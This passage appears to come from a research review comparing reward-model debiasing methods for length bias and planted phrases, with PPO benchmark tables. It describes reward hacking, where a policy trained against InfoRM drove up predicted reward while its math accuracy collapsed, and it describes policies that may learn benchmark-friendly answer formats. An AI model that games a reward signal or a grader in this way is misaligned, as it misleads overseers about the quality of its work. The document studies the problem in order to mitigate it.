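| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
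| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

On GSM8K, the calibration instead pushed the four newer models towards longer answers. This is probably because hard problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The overall slope of score against length is then negative, and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

The effect on quality was mostly small. The largest loss was 3.6 points on GSM8K for the AllenAI model, or about 29 questions. Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned calibration strength for all five models, as in the original implementation, so tuning it might improve the results.

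The correlation with length within prompts did not predict quality either. It measures whether selection still favours longer or shorter responses, but not whether that preference helps. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B developed the strongest preference for short responses, yet its choices improved slightly. In the same experiment, the direction-removal method from *One Bias After Another* moved the AllenAI model's correlation on AlpacaEval from −0.061 to −0.011, but the model's new choices won only 46.2 percent of comparisons.

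### Five treatments for length bias under PPO

Li and colleagues compared more methods than anyone else in this group. They used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, with rewards from DIR and four other treatments of natural length bias. The baseline was a public Skywork reward model without debiasing. They tested the policies on nine benchmarks of mathematics, reading, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and repeated the experiment with OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, a model with no earlier preference training. All figures are accuracies in percent.

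| Reward used for PPO | Llama 3.1, all nine | Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1, other eight | SFT model, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.8 | 32.6 | 66.6 | 55.7 |
| Skywork, no debiasing | 63.3 | 49.0 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 47.2 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 57.9 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 52.1 | 65.4 | 57.7 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 30.6 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
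| DIR | 66.2 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 59.3 |

DIR had the highest average for both starting models. With Llama 3.1, however, TriviaQA alone accounted for 2.6 points of its 3.4-point gain. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many new facts, so it probably learned to give answers in a form the benchmark accepts. Debiasing does not seem to be the reason, because DPO without debiasing brought the same model to 55.1 percent on TriviaQA.

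On the eight benchmarks other than TriviaQA, DIR's gain over the model before PPO shrinks to 0.9 points. InfoRM moves from second-last to second, and PPO with any other reward makes the policy worse. The results for the SFT model support DIR more strongly, since DIR still gains 3.5 points there without TriviaQA.

The same length penalty, 0.001 per unit of length, lowered the average by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 and raised it by 0.9 for the SFT model, so its effect depended on the starting model. It lowered Llama 3.1's score by 8 points on GSM8K and by almost 10 on HumanEval, a coding test.

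Li and colleagues also measured how the policies behave in conversation. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the DIR policy based on Llama 3.1 averaged 679 tokens per response, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the original baseline. On AlpacaEval, its win rate against a GPT-4 model was 31.3 percent, or 19.7 percent after correcting for length. The Skywork policy scored 29.4 and 13.2 percent, so most of DIR's advantage is in quality at a given length. All these policies come from the experiment on natural length bias, whereas Li and colleagues used fixed pairs of responses to evaluate the reward models trained on planted phrases and formatting.

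### The InfoRM collapse in mathematics

InfoRM resisted a planted phrase fairly well in the dialogue test by Yang and colleagues. They also trained reward models on mathematics data without a planted bias and used PPO to optimise a policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B against each one. The first column of the table shows how often the reward model preferred the better of two fixed solutions. The other columns show how often the policy's final answer was correct, first on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark and then on five other sets. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

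| Reward model | Reward model accuracy | Policy, GSM8K and MATH | Policy, five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

InfoRM was 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on fixed pairs, but the policy trained against it was 19.8 points less accurate than the one trained against the ordinary model. During PPO, the reward predicted by InfoRM and the policy's accuracy diverged sharply, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

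Answer format may explain some of the collapse. A grader that looks for a final answer in a particular form can mark a correct solution wrong if the policy leaves that answer out. The losses on individual benchmarks fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 93.6 to 51.4 percent on MAWPS, a set of simple word problems, but only from 80.4 to 71.0 percent on GSM8K. A policy that had lost mathematical ability would normally lose less on the easiest problems. Regrading the solutions by hand would show how many contain the right result in the wrong form. A missing answer is still a failure, since the reward model should have penalised it, but it would be easier to correct than faulty reasoning.

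The collapse shows that a method can resist a planted phrase in one domain and still produce a reward model that is unsafe to optimise against in another. It does not show that the phrase test gave the wrong result for dialogue, because the training data, the base model and the type of test all changed. InfoRM's compression may also have dropped signs that a mathematics solution was incomplete. The collapse also seems atypical of InfoRM, whose policies ended up close to where they had started in the PPO comparison by Li and colleagues.

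The dialogue policies that Yang and colleagues trained are more relevant to the phrase test, although their reward models had learned from the original data without the phrase. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, compared the CausalRM policy's responses with those of the other policies on Anthropic's dialogue data. The CausalRM policy won 54.8 percent of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.1 percent. It won 45.5 percent and lost 16.9 percent against InfoRM's policy, and won 42.3 percent and lost 16.1 percent against GoalRM's. CausalRM came first in both the dialogue comparison and the phrase test, and InfoRM's policy seems to have been at least as good as the ordinary one. But GoalRM's policy did about as well as InfoRM's, although the phrase had reduced GoalRM's accuracy by more than twice as much. The phrase test was thus a rough guide to the dialogue results,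 though this comparison covers only four methods.

### An experiment that is still missing

None of these four groups planted a bias, removed it from the reward model and then trained a policy against that model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did all three, but they measured only how often the policy used the planted phrase.

Testing a debiasing method by training policies requires three reward models. The first is trained on the original data, the second on the same data with a planted phrase, and the third on the planted data with the debiasing method. An experimenter would then train a policy against each reward model, using the same starting model and settings. Apart from chance, the first two policies would differ only because of the planted phrase, so the first provides a target for the debiased policy on every feature. No such target exists for a natural bias, because nobody has a copy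 of the data without it.

Suppose the first policy uses the phrase in 2 percent of its responses, the second in 60 percent and the third in 2 percent. Then the method has removed the planted bias from the policy's behaviour. If the third policy's responses are 30 percent longer than the first's, or its answers are less often correct, the method has had a side effect that counting the phrase would not detect. A fixed phrase suits this comparison better than bold type, because a method aimed at bold type would also remove any natural preference for it, and the third policy could then differ from the first even if the method worked perfectly.
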